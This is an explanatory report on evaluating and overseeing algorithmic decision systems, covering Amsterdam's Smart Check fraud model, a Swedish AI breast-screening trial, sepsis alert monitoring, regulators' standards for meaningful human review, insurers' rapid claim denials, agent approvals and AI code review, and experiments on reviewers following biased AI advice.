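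A better version compares only people just above the cut-off. This is easier with software than with human decision-makers, because the system records each score and the cut-off. It still takes many cases to find enough people near the cut-off, and the scores must mean the same thing in each group. Amsterdam's model used a single cut-off of 0.56 for everyone, but among the applicants it flagged, Dutch people were more often wrongly flagged than non-Dutch people. The averages don't show whether that came from people far above the cut-off or from scores that overstated the risk of Dutch applicants.

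### Silent running and a pilot: Amsterdam's Smart Check

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one example of silent running, in which a hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service hid an AI system's findings from radiologists and used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project writing guidance on such trials, would like them to become mandatory for medical AI, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

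In its first serious test of Smart Check, Amsterdam ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

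The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. They made the opposite mistakes to the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without that comparison, the city could not have known whether the model would make things better or worse.

The project team knew that the city would cancel Smart Check if the bias remained. They reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had warranted investigation and more weight to Western applicants whose cases had. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The city did not notice because parents were not among the groups it compared. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also warned that fixing the average for migrants would not guarantee fair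 treatment of subgroups such as migrant women.

By 2023 the city had completed a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment, and the consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer had approved the project. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register promised training and work instructions to counter automation bias, and said several employees would check a flagged application before any decision. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates, had secured some changes, including the removal of age from the model. But in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The committee had no power to enforce this request, and elected councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

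The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying applications that warranted investigation. Bias also reappeared, but in the opposite direction: women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others.

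Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low, which the city could have raised, but has no simple explanation for the reversal. Some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men and 18.3 per cent of the women, a rate 22 per cent higher. A gap at least that large would appear in about one in 13 such pilots even if the model treated men and women alike. A pilot of this size can reliably show that a tool creates too much work, but is too small to reliably settle modest differences between groups.

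It is also unclear what the city could compare the results with, because two accounts from the same investigation conflict. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which would rule out a direct comparison, while Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application in parallel. Randomly assigning half of the applications to caseworkers would have given the city a comparison group.

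The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing, but accepted that the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He required proof that the model did not discriminate, which seems right for a tool whose results can lead investigators to visit a person's home. The city estimates it had spent around €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

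The city then went back to having caseworkers screen applications, a process it had found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. The register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. Those claims date from before the pilot, and the entry doesn't include the pilot's results.

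### A randomised trial: breast screening in Sweden

A pilot without a comparison group cannot separate a tool's effect from everything else that changed. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so the groups are otherwise alike and comparing them shows the tool's effect. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the final results of one of the largest trials of an AI system.

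Earlier kinds of test had left the effect of AI on breast screening uncertain. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran an AI system on 115,973 past cases from five screening services. The system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first radiologist, but would also have called back more women for further tests. A study of past cases cannot show what radiologists will do when they see the AI's findings.

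A laboratory study can test what a system does to people, but people behave differently in a laboratory. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists examined 758 sets of images, half of which showed cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had found 61 per cent of those cancers. In the test, they found 81 per cent without AI support and 75 per cent with it. Someone relying on that result might have expected AI to make screening worse.

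The Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, an AI system sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the lower-risk images, and two read the rest.

The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. This addresses the problem of unseen outcomes by waiting, since missed cancers are often found later. An employer has no equivalent way to learn how the people it rejected would have performed.

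| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 per cent above the standard one. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the result passed by a small margin but does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The trial also showed a significant improvement in sensitivity with no loss of specificity, and its earlier results showed 44 per cent less reading work for radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

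The 20 per cent limit was a human choice, and at the standard group's rate it corresponds to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. A health service short of radiologists might accept that risk to shorten queues, while patients might prefer a stricter limit. The researchers also planned an interim safety analysis, which covered the first 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, which was good evidence that the AI arrangement was not missing cancers and that the trial could safely continue.

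Few systems are tested this way. HealthDay (2026) reports a study of all 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. Researchers linked 2.5 per cent of them to registered prospective trials, and only three devices had undergone an evaluation of clinical effectiveness. Trials are expensive, and a hospital cannot run one for every piece of software. But the Swedish result is specific to one way of dividing the work between AI and radiologists, so a screening service that used the same software to replace both readers could not rely on it.

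### Monitoring after launch

Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. Even a well-tested system needs monitoring after launch, because the people it scores, the staff who use it and the software itself all change.

The sepsis model shows how slowly this can go. Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, while the first version ran silently in the background. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. They found no sign that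 the new version worked disproportionately badly for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity. Yet by Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, three years after the second was released and four years after the critical study.

If the new one is set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. The alert threshold needed to do this was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether fewer patients died.

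Monitoring also gets harder once staff act on a system's output, because their actions change the outcome that would show whether the output was right. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes clinicians who respond to a prediction and prevent the harm. If a nurse sees an alert and the patient gets treatment early enough to avoid sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records. Alerts can also look more accurate than they are. The four-site study counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt them to do so. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated did not count. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the switch, and found no significant change. Continuing to withhold the output in a random sample of cases would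 give a clearer answer, but few hospitals would withhold a warning that might save a life. There is much less reason to avoid such a test with a hiring score.

Surveys suggest that monitoring is becoming more common in US hospitals, though how common is unclear. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that among hospitals using machine learning in 2024, 70.7 per cent evaluated its accuracy, 56.9 per cent tested it for bias and 58.1 per cent monitored it after launch. A year earlier, 62.6 per cent had evaluated accuracy and 45 per cent had tested for bias. A federal report on the same survey gives 82, 74 and 79 per cent for 2024, according to Healthcare Dive. The figures may differ because Huang and colleagues counted only hospitals that checked all or most of their models. Both sets of figures rely on answers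 typically given by the hospital's chief information officer, and neither shows what the hospital found or whether it changed anything. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for clear ownership and for rules on retiring models, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire them.

A monitoring plan is much easier to enforce if it states in writing what triggers action. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example in which staff review a model every quarter, with separate results for different groups of patients. They must validate the model again if its AUC falls below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence changes by more than 10 per cent. This is a good start, but the example covers only the model's accuracy. It sets no limit on false alarms and doesn't require staff to switch the model off while they validate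 it again.

A quarter can also be too long to wait. The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, because nurses reported that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The model may have become less accurate as the mix of patients changed, or there may have been more alerts than an overstretched ward could handle. The hospital could pause the alerts without knowing which explanation was right. Nurses noticed the problem and had a way to report it, and somebody had the authority to turn the alerts off.

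## What a reviewer of individual decisions needs: authority, information and time

Many people who review AI outputs one case at a time are in a weaker position than Michigan's nurses, whose complaints led the hospital to pause its sepsis alerts. A caseworker may have the authority to clear a fraud flag but no access to the payslips that would show it was wrong, or she may have the payslips but only a minute to read them.

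Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it out.
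- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, and gives proper weight to other people's interests while doing so.

Philosophers usually hold that the first three make someone morally responsible for an outcome. An employer that withholds any of them can't fairly blame the reviewer for the errors she let through.

### The four conditions at work

The table applies the conditions to an invented caseworker who checks fraud flags at a benefits agency.

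| Condition | Met | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the result | She clears a flag and the claimant gets paid. | She clears a flag, but another office has already stopped the payment and ignores her entry. |
| Access to relevant knowledge | She can open the payslips, and knows that the system sometimes confuses people with similar names. | She sees a score of 0.87 and two buttons. |
| Self-control | She can take a break, or put a difficult case aside until the morning. | It is the end of a double shift and she can no longer concentrate. |
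| Fitting intentions | Her manager judges her on whether her decisions are right. | Her bonus depends on how much money the agency recovers. |

An override button doesn't prove that a reviewer has any power. Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no real difference, such as pressing a broken stop button, "pseudo-options". A working stop button is a real option even if using it is costly, because it does halt the production line.

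How much a reviewer must know depends on the job. The caseworker needs to know which mistakes the model tends to make and what happens to a claimant after her decision, but she doesn't need to understand the model's mathematics. The job also affects whether a reviewer can maintain self-control. Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles can be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, which Sterz and colleagues count as a loss of self-control.

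Even a conscientious reviewer can end up with the wrong intentions. For example, the hiring manager's two roles conflict if she can correct an unfair score only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. Paperwork can also discourage overrides. If approving takes one click and overriding takes a report, a reviewer with a doubt she can't easily explain may approve the output anyway. A manager could make the two choices take similar effort by asking for one sentence of reasons for either.

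Losing one condition may also weaken another. In a drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. The finding concerns participants' perceptions, so it doesn't show that they knew less.

Much of the definition depends on how "sufficient" is interpreted. Sterz and colleagues leave the word open deliberately, because a factory robot and an admissions tool require different things, but this gives an employer nearly as much discretion as the law does. They also treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. Anyone who distinguishes them would say that the four conditions make oversight meaningful, and that only a count of errors can show whether it is effective. The conditions are most useful for working out why a review failed, since training, for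 example, won't help a caseworker whose entries nobody reads.

### What regulators ask for

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. It groups its advice under people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the authority based its earlier draft on official guidelines, scientific literature, some court decisions and its employees' experience.

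The UK ICO's draft criteria are in its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where "ADM" stands for automated decision-making. California's rules, issued by the state's privacy agency, took effect in January 2026. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Businesses that already use automated decision-making have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

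The Dutch column below follows the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

| | Dutch guidance | UK draft | California rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Genuine authority to override | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Knowledge | AI literacy, and attention to all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and attention to the relevant data | Ability to interpret the output, and analysis of it with other relevant information |
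| Time | Appropriate timing and a manageable workload | Review before the decision applies to the person, while it can still change | Not part of the definition |
| Evidence | Written policies, and monitoring that includes override rates | A record of how the person was involved | Not part of the definition |

All three regulators ask that reviewers have power and knowledge. Only the Dutch advice on workload addresses self-control, and it does so indirectly. None of the three sets a minimum review time, so an employer could meet most of these criteria on paper while giving its reviewers far too many cases.

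The UK draft is the strictest about coverage. The ICO wants reviewers to apply its criteria to every decision they make about a person, and considers ad hoc spot checks insufficient because some decisions would go unchecked. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, because designers finish their work long before any particular decision. Their choices may affect the result more than a reviewer's, but without a reviewer no one considers the individual applicant's case.

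One of the ICO's examples is less demanding than its criteria. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO accepts this review as meaningful. It doesn't say whether the manager asked the employee for an explanation or checked that the clock was working, which are the things she could add to the software's count.

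Dutch advice on automated selection, published by the country's senate, the Eerste Kamer (2024), goes further by requiring the official handling a case to know how the automated process works and understand how it affects the final decision.

The UK criteria could still change. The ICO's consultation was due to close on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, the Commission still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" (ICO, *AdTech 3.0*, 2026). A statutory code of practice is due to follow.

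EPIC, a US privacy group, objects that the draft deals with an extremely narrow set of automated decisions, because it covers only those with a significant effect and no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's own *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

### What the court asked about Uber's reviewers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions. A real review would have weakened the drivers' rights to an explanation.

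After examining what the staff had done, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's reliance on a "human in the loop" and found that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the evidence included no examples or figures of cases where Uber's Risk team contacted a driver whose account had been temporarily blocked and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

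Such a conversation could have supplied information that the software lacked, such as a driver's innocent reason for an odd route. *Uber judgment*, a comment by the law firm BDK Advokati, concludes that a reviewer must be authorised and competent to change the decision, and must use all the relevant data. It adds that people need a real chance to give their side before the company decides.

According to WageIndicator, the Ola case concerned drivers' earnings profiles, their "fraud probability scores" and how the company allocated rides. In the Uber and Ola rulings together, the court recognised drivers' right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated systems for matching, fraud detection and pricing, as IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings* explains. Eurofound adds that trade secrets did not justify withholding information needed to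 explain the decisions.

To show that its review is real, a company should therefore be able to produce individual cases in which a reviewer looked at something new and count how often that changed the result, rather than only describe its procedure.

### Seventy-two seconds a case

Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for 300 cases, and an adequate review takes 12 minutes (invented figures). She has 72 seconds for each case. At 12 minutes each, she can review 30 a day, a tenth of the total. Reviewing all 300 adequately would take 60 hours, a day's work for ten reviewers.

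In 72 seconds she can read a score and a summary, but she probably can't open a bank statement and compare it with the claim. She could spend the full 12 minutes on each of ten cases that look odd, but the other 290 would then get about 50 seconds each.

The agency has to find out how long an adequate review takes. It could give experienced caseworkers a few dozen old files, some with known mistakes, and time them while they work without a target. The time should include writing down reasons and phoning a claimant where necessary. Sterz and colleagues suggest having reviewers form their own view before they see the output. This makes each review longer, so the agency should time the procedure it intends to use.

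Time records are easy for an outsider to check, but they are better at revealing inadequate review than confirming proper review. An average of two seconds is hard to reconcile with a proper review of a complicated file. Twelve minutes could reflect a proper review, but the file may have been open while the reviewer was doing something else.

### Fast denials in US health insurance

The best-known example of very fast review comes from Cigna, a US health insurer. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it in March 2023 in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna's software, PxDx, compared the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and picked out combinations the company would not pay for. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over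 two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures and doesn't use AI. It also said the check takes place after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and that doctors and patients can appeal.

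This reply is partly right, because matching two codes is simple work and a doctor may have nothing to add if the rule is right. But then the company could say that the denial was automatic and let people challenge it on that basis. A doctor's signature implies that someone with medical knowledge considered the patient, and a patient whose claim is denied after treatment may still owe the money. Both points hold whether or not the software counts as AI.

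Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed. At that stage a US court asks whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had worked.

A lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool used by another insurer, UnitedHealth, is more about authority and intentions than speed. The tool estimates how long an older patient will need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the tool's prediction. For a predicted stay of 17 days, that is a margin of about four hours. An employee with this target may be free to depart from the prediction in any one case, but can't do so often without missing the target.

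UnitedHealth replied that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that doctors make the coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to go ahead, and dismissed others. The staff's targets and how often staff departed from the tool's prediction would be good evidence on whether it was only a guide.

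### When there are more cases than time

When a reviewer has 300 cases and time for 30, her manager has to change which cases reach her or hire more people, because she can't close that gap by working faster.

The agency could start by automating fewer decisions, letting the system pay straightforward claims in full but never refuse a claim. If 240 of the day's 300 claims are straightforward, 60 are left for human review. That is 12 hours of work, which requires two reviewers. This protects claimants better than it protects the budget, because wrong payments go through unchecked unless somebody samples them.

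Another option is to send people only the uncertain cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The probability that the set contains the right answer is at least a level chosen in advance, say 95 per cent. If the set holds a single answer, the decision goes ahead automatically, and if it holds several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. But this restriction somewhat reduces their causal power, because they can't correct the system when the right answer is outside the set. The probability is also an average over cases like those used to set up the method, so it gives little protection to an unusual claimant.

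A reviewer who receives only hard cases through escalation will need more than 12 minutes for many of them, so the manager has to repeat the time calculation.

Random samples can include cases where the system is confident but wrong. With 30 reviews a day, the agency might use 20 for uncertain claims and ten for claims drawn at random from the other 280. The sample barely helps the 270 claimants whose cases nobody opens. Under the UK draft, any significant decisions among those 270 are solely automated, so the legal safeguards for such decisions apply. An agency that samples should disclose this and not describe all 300 decisions as human-reviewed.

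The samples are useful only if they reach a manager who is responsible for system-level oversight and can act on them. She could decide in advance that two wrong refusals of the same kind in a week will send all such claims back to caseworkers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that organisations responding to the Dutch consultation wanted guidance on how to connect individual reviews to system-level oversight. They asked what steps an assessor can take when she doubts the algorithm, and called for clear records of her disagreements.

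The manager also has to decide what happens to cases that no one has reviewed by the end of the day. If they are automatically refused, claimants suffer for the staff shortage. If they wait, the people who set the budget can see the backlog.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the reviewer checks 30 random cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 30 times. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample of *n* cases, statisticians look for the *p* that would produce one only 5 per cent of the time:

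(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

***p* ≈ 3/*n***

Under the rule of three, if a reviewer finds no errors in 30 random cases, the true error rate could still be about 10 per cent. With no errors in 300 cases, it could be about 1 per cent. The agency needs 30 working days to review 300 cases at ten a day. Even then, an error rate of 1 per cent among the 280 daily claims outside the escalation queue would mean nearly three wrong decisions a day.

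The rule holds only if the reviewer recognises every error. If she notices only half of them, the error rate could be about 2 per cent even if she finds no errors in 300 cases. The rule also applies only to the group that the sample represents. If one claimant in ten is a casual worker, the 300 cases include about 30 of them, and the error rate for casual workers could still be around 10 per cent. If the software were updated during the six weeks, she would have to start again.

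### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running commands and sending messages. Its user may have to approve each step, which creates the same shortage of time within a single task. If an agent asks for approval 60 times in an hour, a user who spends a minute on each request has no time left for her own work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

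That may well be a better use of attention. Anthropic reported in another 2026 article, about a mode that replaces many of the approval requests, that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. Most may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people stopped reading them, but when requests are nearly always fine, users learn to expect that the next one will be too. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions users caught, and both come from the company that sells the product.

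In a sensible arrangement, the user agrees the plan at the start and the agent works with limited permissions, for example on a copy of the files. The agent asks for approval before doing anything hard to undo, such as deleting records, paying an invoice or writing to a customer. The approval request should include the consequence ("this will email 412 people") as well as the command, because a user who doesn't know what a command does can't judge whether to approve it. Somebody should also check the finished work against the user's original request, since individually reasonable steps can still produce the wrong result.

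The usual duties still apply when an agent makes decisions about people. Richard Nevinson of the UK regulator said, "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The regulator collected evidence on agents until 20 November 2026 and will use it in its statutory code, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

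### Reviewing code that AI has written

Software companies have long had one engineer check another's changes before they go into a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was helping to write about 90 per cent of changes.

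| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and to have handled the extra changes by approving them without comment. Some of those approvals will have been proper reviews of changes that needed no comment.

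Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, and follow-up fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. This is evidence that thinner review need not quickly lead to disaster, but He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Engineers also reverse a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code.

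They advise companies to plan review capacity as carefully as they plan output. A company should set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. It could also have a senior engineer fully review a random sample of the silently approved changes each month. By the same arithmetic as in the benefits agency example, if thirty sampled changes had no serious faults, as many as one in ten of the silently approved changes could still have one.

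## What experiments show about people who review AI outputs

Reviewers with enough authority, information and time may still miss an AI system's errors or reverse correct outputs. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that they usually do. It covers 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require meaningful oversight. Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look safe.

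Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular output. His criticism therefore applies to reviewers, not to the people who choose a system's target, check its data or test its outcomes.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Some of his evidence comes from people at work. Police in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overrode risk-assessment tools, typically for the worse. They detained defendants whom the tools recommended releasing, and often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score.

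Green also argues that governments and vendors promote an algorithm as better than human judgment, then answer criticism by pointing to the human who checks it. For example, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, and both the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the police leadership had chosen to use it.

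He finds the same contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a reoffending score when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so it has to be good enough to justify those changes.

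Experiments can test only the claim that reviewers fail. The complaint about blame would remain even if reviewers were excellent. If a detective caught every false match, that would not settle whether Detroit should use facial recognition at all, and her success would make the system harder to oppose.

### Fair and discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. As a stand-in for job performance, each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also borrowed experimental money worth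 €4.30, which tripled in value, and then chose how much to repay.

The researchers used the results to train models that recommended whom to hire or lend to. A "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 from the generic one. Participants' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

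Participants followed the AI's advice only about 55 per cent of the time, little more than the 50 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. Despite the warning, they were no less likely to follow the discriminatory AI than the fair one. The advice had a weak influence, but it still changed who benefited.

| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Participants favoured women | Participants favoured Germans |
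| Fair AI | The bias against men disappeared | The bias remained |
| Generic AI | Participants favoured men | Participants favoured Germans |

Human review did not stop the generic AI from discriminating. Leaving gender out of the model did more to equalize the treatment of men and women than the reviewers did, but it could not remove participants' existing preference for Germans. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one.

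Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and not automation bias. That fits the 55 per cent, but it doesn't fit the finding that the generic AI turned a preference for women into a preference for men. People can reject much of the advice they get and still move towards it on average.

Rejecting the advice also cost most participants money. They would have earned more by following either AI every time, and participants with advice earned no more than those without. An employer might not do so well by deferring to a model, since these models had learned from the same applicants and the researchers did not test them on new ones. But the discriminatory model was also the more accurate of the two, and a reviewer could easily face the same conflict between accuracy and fairness at work.

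### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

A US experiment found that people followed biased advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) analysed the choices of 528 participants recruited online. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant picked him. In the remaining scenarios, participants therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

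Participants worked first without advice and then with three sets of recommendations from a simulated AI, one neutral and two biased. To set the moderate bias, the team measured how strongly three real language models favored white candidates, then either copied or reversed that bias. The table shows how likely participants were to choose more white than non-white candidates. The high-status jobs included nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and the low-status jobs included housekeeper and food preparer.

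| Whom the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's advice was moderately biased, participants favoured white candidates about as often as it did. They resisted slightly, and only when the bias was total. Having a low opinion of the AI did little to protect participants from its bias. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45 per cent less likely to prefer white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates.

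The design explains some of this. When four candidates are equally good, people can use a recommendation to break the tie without overlooking a better candidate. The JRC's applicants differed in education, income and interview score, which gave participants reasons to disagree with the AI. The Washington result is therefore a poor guide to how people treat plainly wrong advice, but it is worrying for hiring. No single choice in the experiment was a mistake, so a manager filling one vacancy would have nothing to correct, and only someone who compared many vacancies would see the discrimination.

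Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before the hiring task instead of after it. The test takes about five minutes and measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status. Employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job by up to 13 per cent. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The result concerns stereotypes about jobs and does not show that the test made anyone less likely to follow the AI.

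### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

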